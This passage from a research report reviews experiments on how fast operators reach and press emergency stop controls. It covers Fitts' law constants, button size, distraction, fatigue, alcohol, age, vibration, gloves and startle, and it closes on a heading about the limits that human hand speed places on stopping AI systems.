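| *Collins's measurement* | | | *10* |

The men could plausibly have struck the buttons with several fingers or a flat hand, because they started with three fingers on the touch pad and the buttons stood five eighths of an inch above the surface, where a flat hand could hit them. But Collins did not record which part of the hand made contact. A finger that only grazes the edge may fail to push the button in by the required three sixteenths of an inch, so the effective width is probably somewhat less than S + F.

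The breadth of the hand makes the target large enough to hit with a ballistic movement, one made without a correction, so the target's width has little effect on time. The model still needs an intercept, because it predicts total times of only 41 to 86 milliseconds for a strike with the palm, some 65 to 100 milliseconds less than the men took. Pushing the button in accounts for some of the difference, and a hand also needs a certain minimum time to start moving and travel 4 inches.

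Diameter can still matter despite the small time saving. In the clicking experiments, width helped mainly by preventing misses, and Collins reported times but not misses. A 1986 master's thesis from New Jersey did count failed presses, using emergency stops of the kind fixed to machinery. People pressed an unguarded button faster than a guarded one and failed less often. A 3-inch mushroom button performed better than a plain 7/8-inch one, and redesigning the surface of the mushroom head significantly reduced failed presses under adverse conditions.

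The uncorrected formula predicts that a hand starting 12 inches away will reach the 3-inch mushroom button 116 to 199 milliseconds sooner than the plain button. Evidence from Collins's pendant suggests that the real saving would be smaller, and the main reason to choose the mushroom button is that it is hard to miss.

### Where the time goes

Collins's reaches took about 150 milliseconds, but the fingers started on the pendant, a few inches from the button. In a preliminary experiment by Fukaya, people pressed a key that stood in for an emergency stop when they felt the small robot start to move. They took 390 milliseconds with the hand already on the key and 718 milliseconds with the hand away from it.

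When the people were reading a book and the robot waited two or three minutes before moving, the times were 608 and 922 milliseconds. The reach added 314 milliseconds here and 328 in the other case. The distraction slowed the reaction by about 0.2 seconds but left the reach almost unchanged, which is good evidence for adding up the stages separately, as in the model.

Noticing the fault and deciding to press took 54 percent of the total time when people only waited for the robot, and 66 percent when they were reading. Combining the Japanese figure of 0.53 seconds for reacting to a surprising movement with a reach time like those on Collins's pendant would put the share near 80 percent. Reaction time probably takes up an even larger share in a factory, where a worker may wait months for a fault and no experimenter warns that one is coming.

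How people sensed the robot's movement also affected their times more than the diameter of a button could. At half a metre from the small robot, people took 494 milliseconds if they felt it move, 612 if they saw it and 894 if they could only hear it. The last figure excludes the 30 percent of attempts in which they noticed nothing. At a metre and a half, they failed to hear the robot half the time. With a larger robot and the stop button already in their hand, people were still faster when they felt the movement (224 milliseconds) than when they saw it (254).

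Fukaya tried to remove the need to decide to press the stop button by fixing it to the robot's arm. If a worker kept a hand on the button, a runaway arm was supposed to press the button against the hand. People responded slightly faster, but the arm never pressed the button this way. Nobody could hold a hand firmly in mid-air for long, so they rested it on the arm, which carried it along until they noticed and pushed the button with a finger. One person complained that the fixed position was tiring.

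Reaching for the button takes less time than reacting, but it can still determine whether a person stops the robot in time. Fukaya calculates that a person standing half a metre from the larger robot would have half a second to stop it if its arm ran out of control at full speed. A person with a hand already on the button needs 390 milliseconds and would on average succeed, ignoring the robot's braking time, but a person who has to reach for it needs 718 milliseconds and would be too late.

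At the welding plant that Helander and Karwan visited, an operator stepped up to the arm about 30 times a day to clean spatter off the welding tip and could not reach the emergency stop from there. Movement time would have to include getting back to the control panel, which constants fitted to 4-inch hand movements don't account for.

More recent Japanese studies examine where to put the button. Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *Overall Measurement of Emergency Stop Characteristics for Robot Coexisting with Human Being*, used a stereo camera to track people's movements in three dimensions as they operated an emergency stop, and scaled the possible button positions to each person's height. They regard speed and certainty as conflicting aims. Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2016), in *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device*, looked for the position that best balances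 the two. Ikeda and Suzuki (2015), in *Measurement of Overall Stopping Performance with Emergency Stop Operation Characteristics for Robots*, proposed measuring the person's movement and the robot's braking together, since a robot that takes longer to stop needs a button that people can reach sooner.

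## What do fatigue, distraction, alcohol and age change?

Most of the volunteers in these experiments were young, and nearly all of them knew that they would soon have to press something. An operator on a night shift may be tired, busy with other work, slightly drunk or forty years older. Such a condition can affect a press in four ways:

- It can delay the start of the movement, by the same amount for any button.
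- It can raise the intercept of Fitts' law, which adds the same time to every movement, easy or hard.
- It can steepen the slope, which costs most time on small or distant buttons. If b rose from 200 to 220 milliseconds per bit, an operator 300 pixels away would need 83 milliseconds longer to reach the 18-pixel stop button and 46 longer to reach the 78-pixel one.
- It can widen the spread, so that some presses come much later than the average or land much farther from the centre, even if the average stays the same.

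A larger button reduces the time lost to a steeper slope and registers presses that land off centre, but it doesn't make an operator start moving sooner. Researchers have to time movements at several levels of difficulty to tell a higher intercept from a steeper slope, and few have done this with impaired people.

### Mental fatigue

In *Effect of mental fatigue on speed–accuracy trade-off*, Rozand and colleagues (2015) had ten people point at targets of five difficulty levels, as fast and accurately as they could, before and after 90 minutes of demanding mental work. Their movements took 4.1 percent longer after the work, regardless of difficulty. When the same people watched a documentary instead, their times did not change.

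If fatigue lengthens every movement time by 4.1 percent, the intercept and the slope both rise by 4.1 percent. A tired operator would then need 36 milliseconds more to press the small stop button and 21 milliseconds more to press the large one. If fatigue instead adds the same number of milliseconds to every movement, only the intercept rises. The experiment probably could not distinguish these two possibilities with ten people, but the difference is small enough for a designer to ignore.

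Rozand and colleagues suggest that tired people may prepare their movements differently, and so move more slowly, to avoid missing. Their volunteers also imagined the movements, and these imagined movements slowed by 9.6 percent. This may explain why Jacquet, Poulin-Charronnat and colleagues (2021), in *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, cite the experiment as showing that real movements slowed by about 10 percent.

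Jacquet and colleagues studied how long the effect lasts. Fifteen people spent 32 minutes on a fast test in which letters and digits alternated on a screen. They had to spot repeated letters and sort the digits into odd and even. Before the test, right after it, and 10 and 20 minutes later, they used a pencil to reach for 40 targets on a touchscreen, at eight levels of difficulty.

Straight after the test, the volunteers felt much more tired but moved as fast as before. Over the next 20 minutes they felt better but moved more slowly, and the slowdown was statistically significant by the end. They missed no more often than at the start. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that switching to a new task had briefly hidden the effect of fatigue on speed. Boredom with pointing could also explain the slowdown, because no comparison group did the pointing without the mental test. In a pilot experiment,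 people repeated the pointing five times after a shorter mental test without slowing down, which counts against boredom but does not rule it out. If the delayed effect is real, operators can't judge from how they feel whether a short break has restored their speed.

An average over 40 movements may also hide a delay in the first one, and an operator presses a stop control only once. According to Jacquet and colleagues, a later study by Rozand's team found that mental fatigue slowed only the first movement after the mental work, by 6 percent. For the small stop button, 6 percent is 53 milliseconds.

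The hand seems to stay steady after long mental work. Budini, Labanca and colleagues, in *Tremor, finger and hand dexterity and force steadiness, do not change*, gave 15 people 100 minutes of mental work while 14 others watched a film. The work had no detectable effect on hand tremor, on the steadiness of a pinch, or on how well people placed pins in holes or guided a loop along a bent wire. The researchers tested people only after the work had ended, so their hands may have been less steady during it.

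### Time on task

An overseer is more likely to be tired by watching the system than by an earlier task such as a puzzle. Psychologists call this the effect of time on task. *Visually guided movement with increasing time-on-task* (Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reports three mouse-pointing experiments that measured how long people took to start each movement and how long the movement took. As the session went on, people started later but moved faster, so the total time stayed constant. They also became less accurate, mainly in the second experiment.

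Tired people started later but moved faster, so their total time showed no change. Hasty movements vary more in where they land, however, so a tired operator may reach for the button at the usual time and miss it. Within individuals, later starts were not significantly linked to faster movements, so the haste does not look like an effort to make up for lost time. Matuz and colleagues describe it as a more impulsive way of moving and attribute the late starts to a general decline in alertness.

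Csathó, Van der Linden and colleagues (2026) also found late starts, but not faster movements, in *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue*. Twenty-six students kept the cursor on a square at the bottom of the screen and waited between half a second and seven seconds for an arrow, which indicated whether to move to a square in the top left or top right corner. After about 30 minutes without a break, they were slower to start, but movement time did not change significantly overall. Both target squares were 100 pixels wide and 1,131 pixels away, a difficulty of 3.6 bits, so the experiment can't separate the intercept from the slope.

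In some trials, the arrow had others on either side that pointed the opposite way. The students then started later, moved more slowly and strayed farther from the direct path. Overall, this interference did not increase as the students tired, although Csathó and colleagues had expected it to. It increased only for responses to the left square. In a second experiment with 27 other students, the target jumped to the top centre of the screen in about one trial in eleven, just as the cursor started moving. The students did not become slower to redirect the cursor as they spent longer on the task, but with only eight jumps in each ten-minute block, a small effect would have been hard to detect.

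After the half hour, the students got a message that the experiment would end much sooner if they worked faster and more accurately. This was untrue, but they started and moved faster in both experiments, and those who had been slowest improved most. They reported feeling just as tired as before. Much of the slowing therefore came from reduced effort, which people can restore when they have a reason. An operator who sees a serious fault has such a reason, so their hand may move at nearly full speed, but this motivation comes too late to help them notice the fault.

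### Lost sleep

The evidence on sleep and movement time conflicts. In *Sleep Deprivation Influences Trial-to-Trial Transfer but Not Task Performance*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2022) kept five people in a closed room for a week, alternating 24 hours awake with eight hours of sleep. At the end, they used a mouse to hit bars 1.1 or 2.3 centimetres tall. Their movement times did not differ significantly from those ten days later, after normal sleep, and the extra time for the smaller bar did not change either. That suggests the slope in Fitts' law did not change, but a sample of five could have been too small to detect a moderate change.

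Csipo, Lipecz and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep deprivation impairs cognitive performance, alters task-associated cerebral blood flow*, did find that ten men moved more slowly after 24 hours without sleep. In their test, one of five targets lit up, and the men let go of a button to touch that target. The time from letting go to touching the target rose significantly. Part of the increase may be thinking time, because a person who lets go before deciding which target to touch will finish deciding on the way. The mouse task had only one target, so it did not involve this choice.

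There is much better evidence that sleep loss delays the start of a movement. A meta-analysis of 70 studies, cited in *Chronic short sleep duration lengthens reaction time*, found that one or two days without sleep harms attention in simple tasks more than memory or the speed of thought. The paper itself found that people who regularly sleep too little also react more slowly, and that the delay does not arise in preparing the movement.

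Lack of sleep makes response times more variable as well as longer. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men whose sleep was short for a week reacted more slowly to a simple signal and had more lapses, in which they took over half a second to respond or did not respond at all. They still had more lapses after two nights of recovery sleep. Short sleep did not significantly affect how well they kept a moving object in the centre of a screen. Shen and colleagues cite a similar finding that soldiers who had gone 72 hours without sleep reacted more slowly and were worse at telling friends from enemies, but shot as accurately as before.

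Time of day also matters. In *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, people who stayed awake all night did worst at four and seven in the morning on tests of vigilance, multitasking and stopping a response they had begun.

### Alcohol

Moderate drinking slightly delays the start of a movement and usually doesn't change the average movement time, but people make more mistakes. Datar (1988), in *The Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Planning for Movement*, tested twelve men twice, once with a blood alcohol level of about 0.056 percent and once after a placebo that tasted of vodka. When a light came on, they moved a finger 9.5 centimetres to a button 4 centimetres wide.

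Alcohol lengthened the average reaction time from 285 to 303 milliseconds, or 6 percent. When any of four buttons might be the right one, reaction time rose from 317 to 344 milliseconds. Movement time did not change significantly. Errors more than doubled, but they included false starts, wrong buttons and very slow responses, so the result does not show how often the men aimed at the right button and missed. The task, with a difficulty of only 1.8 bits, was too easy to reveal whether alcohol makes movement time rise faster with difficulty.

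In a second experiment, Datar told the men in advance which movement they would have to make. This helped them less after drinking. An early warning that a system is behaving oddly may therefore help a drunk operator less than a sober one.

In *Acute Alcohol Consumption Impairs Controlled but Not Automatic Processes*, Johnston, Timney and Goodale (2013) had twelve men point at small lights on a board, both sober and with blood alcohol between about 0.06 and 0.08 percent. The men took 249 milliseconds to start moving after drinking and 214 when sober, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Their movements took 443 milliseconds after drinking and 440 when sober. Their average distance from the target did not change significantly either, but the area over which their landing points scattered grew by 34 percent, from 120 to 162 square millimetres.

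That corresponds to about 16 percent more scatter in each direction. According to a formula by Wobbrock and colleagues, this would raise the chance of missing from 3.9 to 7.5 percent for somebody who takes the time Fitts' law predicts. With half a second to move, the chance would rise from 53 to 59 percent for the small stop button and from 0.6 to 1.9 percent for the large one. These figures are only a guide, because the men pointed with a finger, not a mouse. They suggest that a large button protects a drunk operator well against missing, even though alcohol barely changes movement time.

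In one trial in five, the light jumped sideways as the man's finger started moving. Six of the men were told to stop their hand when this happened. They failed to stop 18 percent of the time when sober and 38 percent of the time after drinking. After drinking, an operator who starts to press a control and then sees that it is the wrong one, or that there was no fault, will be less able to stop.

Some experiments do find a change in movement time. Timney, Matson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol on the Kinematics of Reaching and Grasping*, asked people with a blood alcohol level of about 0.08 percent to pick up blocks. Their reaches tended to be slower for every block size and distance, which looks more like a higher intercept than a steeper slope. Alcohol may have slowed the reach because closing the fingers around a block takes more control than touching a light.

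The effect of alcohol also depends on practice. Datar describes earlier work in which alcohol slowed people's choices only when the link between signal and response was unfamiliar. Alcohol also affected people less on tests they had done many times. Few operators press a stop control often enough for it to become familiar.

### Other tasks and older operators

Distraction slows a person's reaction much more than their hand movement, as tests of people reading a book beside the small robot showed. Reading may not explain the whole delay, because the readers also waited a long time for the robot to move, and Fukaya found that such a wait slowed even people with nothing else to do. The readers' response times also varied more. With the hand already on the key, the standard deviation was 136 milliseconds among readers and 43 milliseconds among people who only had to wait a few seconds.

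Fukaya then compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24, using a larger robot. They held the emergency stop in one hand, so the times below include almost no time spent moving. They either watched the robot's arm or rested their other hand on it to feel it start. Sometimes they also had to read numbers aloud from a screen, or add one to each digit before saying it.

| Way of sensing the robot | Other task | Younger people (ms) | Older people (ms) |
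|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | None | 197 | about 236 |
| Touch | Reading numbers | 225 | 296 |
| Touch | Adding to digits | 292 | 440 |
| Sight | None | 237 | 263 |
| Sight | Reading numbers | 310 | 377 |

(The first figure for the older people is calculated from the average for all thirteen.)

When people had no other task, the two age groups did not differ significantly in speed. When they had another task, the older people were clearly slower. The older people also varied more. Three of the nine were about as fast as the younger people, and the rest were slower, though none had any particular physical problem. This pattern fits a large literature, described in *Some Performance Effects of Age and Low Blood Alcohol Levels*, that attributes much of the apparent mental decline of old age to slower processing of information.

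The spread in response times matters most when there is a deadline. Fukaya calculated that if a robot arm is 30 centimetres from the person teaching it and moving at 30 centimetres a second, the person has about half a second to respond for the arm to stop halfway. While adding numbers, the older people averaged 440 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but with a standard deviation of 141 milliseconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about a third of their presses would come too late, compared with about 1 percent for the younger people. These percentages are rough, because real response times usually include more very slow ones than a bell curve does.

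Fukaya doubts that it would be enough for an employer to test older workers and give this kind of work only to the fast ones, because a person who reacts quickly in a short test may not stay alert when nothing happens for a long time. He recommends safety devices that do not depend on anyone's reactions.

None of these experiments timed older people's reaches separately, so they do not show whether the slope gets steeper with age. This matters when choosing a button's size, because if the slope does get steeper, a small button would slow older operators more than younger ones.

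### Compared with blur

The table compares these effects with that of blur for a stop button 300 pixels away. The figures come from different tasks and people, so only the large differences mean much.

| Condition | What it slows | Added time, 18-pixel button (ms) | Added time, 78-pixel button (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest blur (Tomihari and colleagues) | Movement | 282 | about 200 |
| 90 minutes of mental work (Rozand and colleagues) | Movement | 36 | 21 |
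| Alcohol, four possible buttons (Datar) | Start | 27 | 27 |
| Adding to digits, younger people (Fukaya) | Start | 95 | 95 |
| Adding to digits, older people (Fukaya) | Start | 204 | 204 |

Strong blur slows the movement several times as much as mental fatigue does. Only distraction by a second task delays a press about as much as strong blur does, and that delay comes before the hand moves. Averages understate the harm from sleep loss and alcohol, because much of that harm consists of lapses and wrong or inaccurate presses.

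A larger button can make up for a late start. Replacing the 18-pixel button with the 78-pixel one saves 373 milliseconds of movement time whether or not the person starts late, and that is more than any delay in the table. An older operator doing sums could therefore press the large button sooner than an undistracted one could press the small button, provided that the distracted operator notices the fault.

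### Several impairments at once

In Fukaya's experiment, age and a second task, adding numbers, together slowed people by more than the sum of their separate effects. When people felt the robot move, age alone added about 39 milliseconds and the task alone added 95, for a sum of 134. But older people doing the task took 243 milliseconds longer than younger people without it. The exact size of the excess is uncertain because the experiment had only four younger people.

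Studies disagree on how the effects of age and alcohol combine. Datar cites a 1971 experiment by Moskowitz and Burns on ten men aged 21 to 40, in which the two effects added up. In a later study by Linnoila and colleagues, in which people tracked a moving target, the effects reinforced each other. Datar also cites a review that found alcohol most consistently affects doing several things at once, so drinking may be a particular problem for anyone who watches an AI agent's log while doing other work.

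None of these researchers also blurred what people saw. Adding the delay from blur to the delay from distraction gives a reasonable first estimate for an operator affected by both, but the result for age and distraction suggests the true delay could be longer. A person struggling to see the cursor has less attention for anything else.

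## Do the laboratory formulas hold on real control panels?

Most experiments on Fitts' law took place in laboratories. Zheng and Wang, in *Exploring Fitts' Law in Web Browsing*, note that this casts doubt on whether the law holds in everyday computer use. There is more reason to doubt that it holds in emergencies. Volunteers in an experiment are calm and repeat a movement hundreds of times toward a target they already know. An operator may press a stop button once in a career, and may be badly frightened and have to look for the button first. Researchers also report average times, but a single slow press can cause an accident.

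Fitts' law holds well for ordinary mouse use. *Fitts' Law in the Wild* describes 2 million mouse movements that 24 people made over several months. The movement times followed the law once the researchers had filtered out noise. Because many movements were not straight, they also tried adding a term for the extra path length. Filtering is reasonable in a study of typical movements, but it may remove the unusual, slow ones that matter most for a stop button.

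### Constants from two cockpits

In a flight simulator in Delft, 14 people, nearly all students, changed an aircraft's course by turning a heading knob, typing on a keypad, or dragging a marker across a touchscreen. The times in the table exclude thinking beforehand and the initial reach to the control.

| Control | Intercept (ms) | Slope (ms per bit) | R² | Accuracy | Time at 2 bits (ms) | Time at 4 bits (ms) |
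|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading knob | 155 | 495 | 0.97 | 96% | 1,144 | 2,134 |
| Keypad | 338 | 92 | 0.84 | 99% | 521 | 705 |
| Touchscreen | 212 | 180 | 0.88 | 95% | 573 | 934 |

Fitts' law fitted all three controls, including the knob, for which distance and width are angles. But the constants differ so much that using the knob's constants to predict the time for a 4-bit movement on the keypad would give three times the correct value.

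The range is even wider for devices that move a cursor. *Performance, Characteristics, and Error Rates of Cursor Control Devices* compares five that a cockpit might use. The slowest, a control built into the throttle and stick, reached 0.7 bits per second, and the fastest, a touchscreen, reached 3.7. At those rates, the 4.14-bit movement to the small stop button would take 5.9 seconds with the throttle-and-stick control and 1.1 seconds with the touchscreen.

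Constants can carry over between similar devices. *Experimental Quantification of Times Needed to Comply With Air Traffic Control Advisories* (Vogel, Thiel and Fricke, 2015) tested how quickly seven students and two airline pilots responded to recorded instructions in an Airbus A320 simulator in Dresden. The researchers had predicted 280 milliseconds per key on the cockpit keypad, a standard figure for touch-typing at a desk, but people took 600 to 750. The Delft constants give 613 milliseconds for a typical 3-bit movement between keys, which is within the measured range.

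The Delft keys needed a firm push, and people sometimes pressed one too lightly and moved on to the next. Fitts' law would correctly predict how long such a movement took, even though the press had failed. An operator could make the same mistake with a stiff stop button, especially if nothing confirms that the press registered.

### Reaching for a knob in an airliner

The Dresden experiment also measured how long people took to reach a control. The clock started at the word that told them which control to use, such as "climb" or "turn", and stopped at their first input, so the time includes the reaction as well as the reach. Four controls lay 30 to 60 centimetres from the right knee, where Vogel and colleagues assumed the hand was resting. Fitts' law explained 95 percent of the variation between the four average times.

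That support is limited because the easiest and hardest reaches differ by less than 0.6 bits, and almost any rising line would fit four points over so short a range. The fitted slope is about 420 milliseconds per bit, several times the 70 to 120 that Helander and colleagues used for a hand reaching for a stop button. At 100 milliseconds per bit, the farthest knob should have taken 56 milliseconds longer to reach than the nearest key, but it took about 240 milliseconds longer.

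Something besides distance and width must have slowed people. The speed and heading knobs are the same size and only 3 centimetres apart, yet their average times differ by nearly 90 milliseconds. Vogel and colleagues suspect that people kept their hand nearer the knobs than the knee, but they had no video to check. An operator's hand may also be somewhere the designer did not expect.

The students had trained for three sessions before the measurements began, and each then made hundreds of adjustments. Their responses were faster and less varied when instructions came every 5 seconds instead of every 15. Greater alertness may explain this, but the busiest flights also came late in the schedule, when the students had practised most. Either explanation suggests that an overseer who waits hours for a fault will be slower than these students.

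The students did not always choose the quickest method, either. To send the aircraft straight to a waypoint, they could pick its name from a list, which took 3.7 seconds, or type it, which took 5.5 seconds. They typed it 94 percent of the time, perhaps because typing worked whatever the list showed. An operator with two ways to halt a system may likewise use the slower one because they trust it.

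### The slowest responses

Suppose a stop must come within two seconds of a fault to prevent harm. Whether the operator meets this limit depends on the whole spread of response times, because a quick press on one occasion does not make up for a late one on another. Vogel and colleagues describe a similar threshold in a simulation of air traffic. Delays of up to about 5 seconds in changing speed, heading or altitude hardly affected the risk of a collision, but further delay affected it strongly.

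In the Dresden data, each control's response times had a minimum and trailed off toward the slow side. Vogel and colleagues fitted them with a Weibull distribution, a curve that can take this shape. Under it, the share of responses later than a time t is:

P(later than t) = exp[−((t − m)/s)^r]

Here m is the minimum time, s sets how far the times spread out, and r sets the shape of the curve. For the heading knob, m is 0.340 seconds, s is 1.358 seconds and r is 2.285. With a time limit of two seconds, (2 − 0.340)/1.358 is 1.222. Raising that to the power 2.285 gives 1.58. Since exp(−1.58) is 0.21, people would be late 21 percent of the time, although their average of 1.54 seconds is well within the limit.

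| Control | Distance (cm) | Average (s) | Later than 2 s | Time exceeded once in 100 responses (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-to key | 30 | 1.36 | 7% | 2.4 |
| Speed knob | 50 | 1.45 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Heading knob | 53 | 1.54 | 21% | 3.0 |
| Altitude knob | 60 | 1.60 | 15% | 2.4 |

The altitude knob has the slowest average time, as Fitts' law predicts for the farthest control, but people miss the deadline more often with the heading knob. A designer who chose between the two positions by average time would pick the heading knob's, even though it leads to more late responses.

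The figures for rare, slow responses are rough. Vogel and colleagues fitted the curves to the bulk of the data and warn that this can reduce accuracy at the slow end. They describe all the measured distributions as skewed toward slow times, but the fitted curve for the altitude knob is almost symmetrical, so it probably understates how often people were very slow.

The two pilots' average time was about the same as the students', but the middle half of the pilots' times covered a considerably wider range. Each pilot flew only one measured flight, so this may be chance. It could also mean that the heavily drilled students were more consistent than real pilots.

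### Vibration

Touchscreens are replacing knobs and switches in many cockpits, but vibration makes them hard to use. For *Target Size Guidelines for Interactive Displays on the Flight Deck*, Avsar, Fischer and Rodden tested a small tablet on 12 training flights in Spanish rescue helicopters. Pilots could not safely take part, so 14 hoist operators and rescue swimmers tapped red circles that appeared at random places on the screen. They either held the tablet or reached for it on a window mount 65 centimetres away, about as far as a pilot's main instruments.

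The table shows missed taps per 100 targets. A person could miss the same target several times, because it stayed on the screen until they hit it. Vibration was strongest while the helicopter changed between cruising and hovering.

| Target width (mm) | All conditions | Tablet held, cruising | Tablet fixed, changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 35 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
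| 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The smallest and largest circles are about the size of the 18-pixel and 78-pixel stop buttons. The smallest circle had 32 more misses per 100 targets in the worst condition than in the best, while the largest had 2 more. Making the target larger therefore removed most of the extra misses caused by vibration and the tablet's position. Avsar and colleagues recommend 20-millimetre targets for safety-critical tasks and for fixed screens that people must stretch to reach. In *The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), 18-millimetre targets had the fewest errors and 21-millimetre targets were the quickest to press, which agrees well with this advice.

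On the ground, people missed equally often whether they held the tablet or reached for it. Their miss rates differed only in the air, where a held tablet moved with the body and one on the window shook separately, so a test in a quiet office would not have revealed the problem.

The helicopter crews worked at a normal pace and aimed to be accurate, so people in a hurry would probably miss more. But eight of them tried to steady their hand on the tablet, and the researchers asked them not to. A real operator could steady their hand this way.

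*Turbulent Touch*, by Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, simulated turbulence with a moving platform that carried both the screen and the person. Eighteen people selected targets with a touchscreen, with a trackball, and with a touchscreen under a clear plastic sheet that had a hole over each target. Across the three methods, strong vibration doubled the average selection time from 1.16 to 2.36 seconds. The standard deviation rose by a larger factor, from 0.68 to 1.80 seconds, so the slowest selections were delayed the most.

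Fitts' law with a single slope can't describe these times. Halving the target width from 16 to 8 millimetres added 838 milliseconds, or about 1,030 per bit. Increasing the distance from 24 to 127 millimetres added only 250 milliseconds, or 127 per bit. Width also mattered more than distance in the metronome experiment by Wobbrock and colleagues, but by a much smaller margin. On a shaking panel, enlarging the stop button should help far more than moving it closer.

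For the 8-millimetre targets, the bare touchscreen was the fastest of the three devices on a still platform and the slowest on a vibrating one. Nobody selected a wrong target with the trackball, even in the strongest vibration.

Large targets may not be enough in heavy turbulence. In a follow-up, four people selected targets 13 and 24 millimetres wide under the strongest vibration. The bare touchscreen registered 69 misplaced touches per 100 selections, compared with 11 with the plastic sheet. Most people in the main experiment steadied themselves by gripping the edge of the screen with a thumb and stretching a finger to the target, which is easier if the target is near an edge.

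The shaking also made people touch the right target a second time by accident as they lifted their finger. Cockburn and colleagues found that 28 percent of wrong selections on the bare touchscreen came within 200 milliseconds of a correct one, and suggest ignoring touches that follow so quickly. Without that precaution, if the same button stops and restarts a system, an accidental second touch could restart the system the operator had just stopped.

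### Moving bodies and heavy arms

An operator whose body is moving spends the extra time on visual correction. In *Investigating 3D Selection Performance While Running in Extended Reality*, Li, Knibbe and colleagues had 22 regular runners touch virtual spheres 2 to 4 centimetres wide while standing, walking and running on a treadmill. The spheres appeared in a headset that also showed the real room, and the runners confirmed each selection by squeezing a trigger in the other hand.

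| Speed (km/h) | Intercept (ms) | Slope (ms per bit) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 192 | 0.93 |
| 4.5 | 138 | 248 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 269 | 289 | 0.73 |

At 9 kilometres an hour, the first, fast part of the movement took as long as it did when the runners stood still, but the corrections took twice as long. Running increased the slope of the Fitts' law line by half and barely changed the intercept, so it added 0.40 seconds for the smallest sphere at the longest distance but only 0.21 seconds for the largest sphere at the shortest distance. One would expect this if small, distant targets need more correction.

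The runners also missed more than 30 percent of the time at that speed, and Fitts' law described their times less well. Li and colleagues conclude that touching virtual targets is probably unsuitable for runners. A physical button would be easier because it stops the hand. An operator can usually stop running before pressing a button, but someone in a moving vehicle can't stop the motion as easily.

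Fitts' law also has no term for where a control is relative to the body. In *Exploring Potential Benefits and Challenges of Touch Screens on the Flight Deck*, Avsar (2017) found that the position of a touchscreen in a simulated cockpit significantly affected how well people used it. When Avsar put weights on people's wrists to imitate the forces in a tight turn, they performed much worse and got tired. In the original tapping task, a stylus sixteen times as heavy slowed people by at most 12 percent. One likely reason is that a person reaching for a cockpit screen has to hold the whole arm up.

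### Gloves

Workers near machinery often wear gloves, but most of the helicopter crews had taken theirs off for the tapping test. A glove makes the finger wider and so more likely to touch the next button. It also dulls the sense of touch and can slip.

Berkhout, Anderson and colleagues (1992) studied whether gloved operators need more space between push buttons in *Gloved Operator Performance Study*. Seventy-two students used panels with gaps of 13, 19 or 25 millimetres, either bare-handed or in one of five kinds of glove. When the students set their own pace, they were faster with the two smaller gaps than with the largest. The error counts did not establish whether the smaller gaps were safe. When the task set the pace, students with larger hands were faster but made more errors. A generous gap is still sensible for a stop button, because hitting the wrong control can be worse than having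 to reach slightly farther.

How much gloves slow a person depends on the glove and the control. Berkhout and colleagues describe experiments in which Bradley tested 18 gloves on five controls. Gloves affected use of the push button more than the knob, the toggle switch or either lever. People were slower in slippery gloves, such as wool ones, and in loose gloves with empty space at the fingertips. A stiff glove made little difference to pressing a button, although it hindered fine adjustments.

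Bradley's buttons had rounded tops, which made slipping more likely. The usual mushroom-shaped emergency stop also has a rounded top, but it is big enough to strike with the palm, so a slip should matter less, though none of these glove studies tested that.

### The word STOP

A button's label can affect how people move to it, even when the button's size and distance stay the same. In *Cursor movements to targets labelled “stop”* (Phillips, Pringle and colleagues, 2023), 18 people used a mouse to move a cursor to targets labelled STOP or GO. On some trials, the command "MOVE!" also appeared. The labels had little effect on how soon people started moving, but they changed how the cursor slowed near the target, and people hit the STOP targets less accurately.

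Phillips and colleagues think the word causes a conflict because it can mean both "press this to prevent harm" and "don't touch". People seem to resolve the conflict only as the cursor approaches the button. Blur and running disrupt this same part of the movement, so a small stop button may be especially vulnerable.

The effect may be weaker in a real emergency. The volunteers had to move to a target labelled with an instruction to stop, whereas the label on a machine's stop control matches what the operator wants to do. The experiment is still a good reason to make a stop control recognisable by its shape and colour as well as its label, and to let operators practise with the real control.

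### Startle

A sudden fault can make people move before they have decided to do anything. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied this with 29 people who answered quiz questions on a tablet while a robot arm worked nearby. Sometimes the arm moved toward them at 0.25 to 1 metre a second and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two observers then searched the videos for signs of startle and surprise, such as blinking, twitching, dodging and freezing.

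Freezing would delay a press, and dodging could carry the hand away from the button. Fitts' law describes only deliberate movement toward a target, so it can't predict either effect. Kirschner and colleagues did not time anyone pressing a stop control, and the size of the delay is unknown. Only the arm's first approach was a surprise, because people expected the later ones.

To make the robot less startling, they used the videos to work out how fast the arm could move at each distance without provoking many involuntary movements, and programmed it to stay below that speed. In a small trial, this prevented such movements in five out of six cases.

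### Comparing layouts and proving reliability

For a given device, the formulas are a good guide to which of two buttons is easier to press. Larger targets were quicker to select on the moving platform and were missed less often in the helicopters, and running hampered people less when targets were larger and closer. A designer can therefore trust the prediction that a 78-pixel stop button is faster to press than an 18-pixel one at the same distance, and can expect vibration to widen the gap. The choice between a touchscreen, a trackball and a physical button needs a test under working conditions, because vibration can reverse their ranking.

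The predicted time of 512 milliseconds for the large button is much less certain, because its constants come from a single mouse experiment. Even if this average is correct, we can't tell from it how often an operator will be late.

Researchers need a large number of timed presses to show that late ones are rare. If people make n independent presses and none is late, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true share of late presses is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one press in a thousand is late would therefore take about 3,000 presses with none late. The 12 men who tested emergency stops on teach pendants made 720 presses in total. Even if every press had been in time, that would only have put the share below about 0.4 percent, and repeated presses by the same man are not fully independent.

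The participants also expected those 720 presses, and a person can be truly surprised only once or twice in an experiment. Testing a rare emergency press to the same standard would therefore take thousands of people.

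## When does hand speed limit human control of an AI system?

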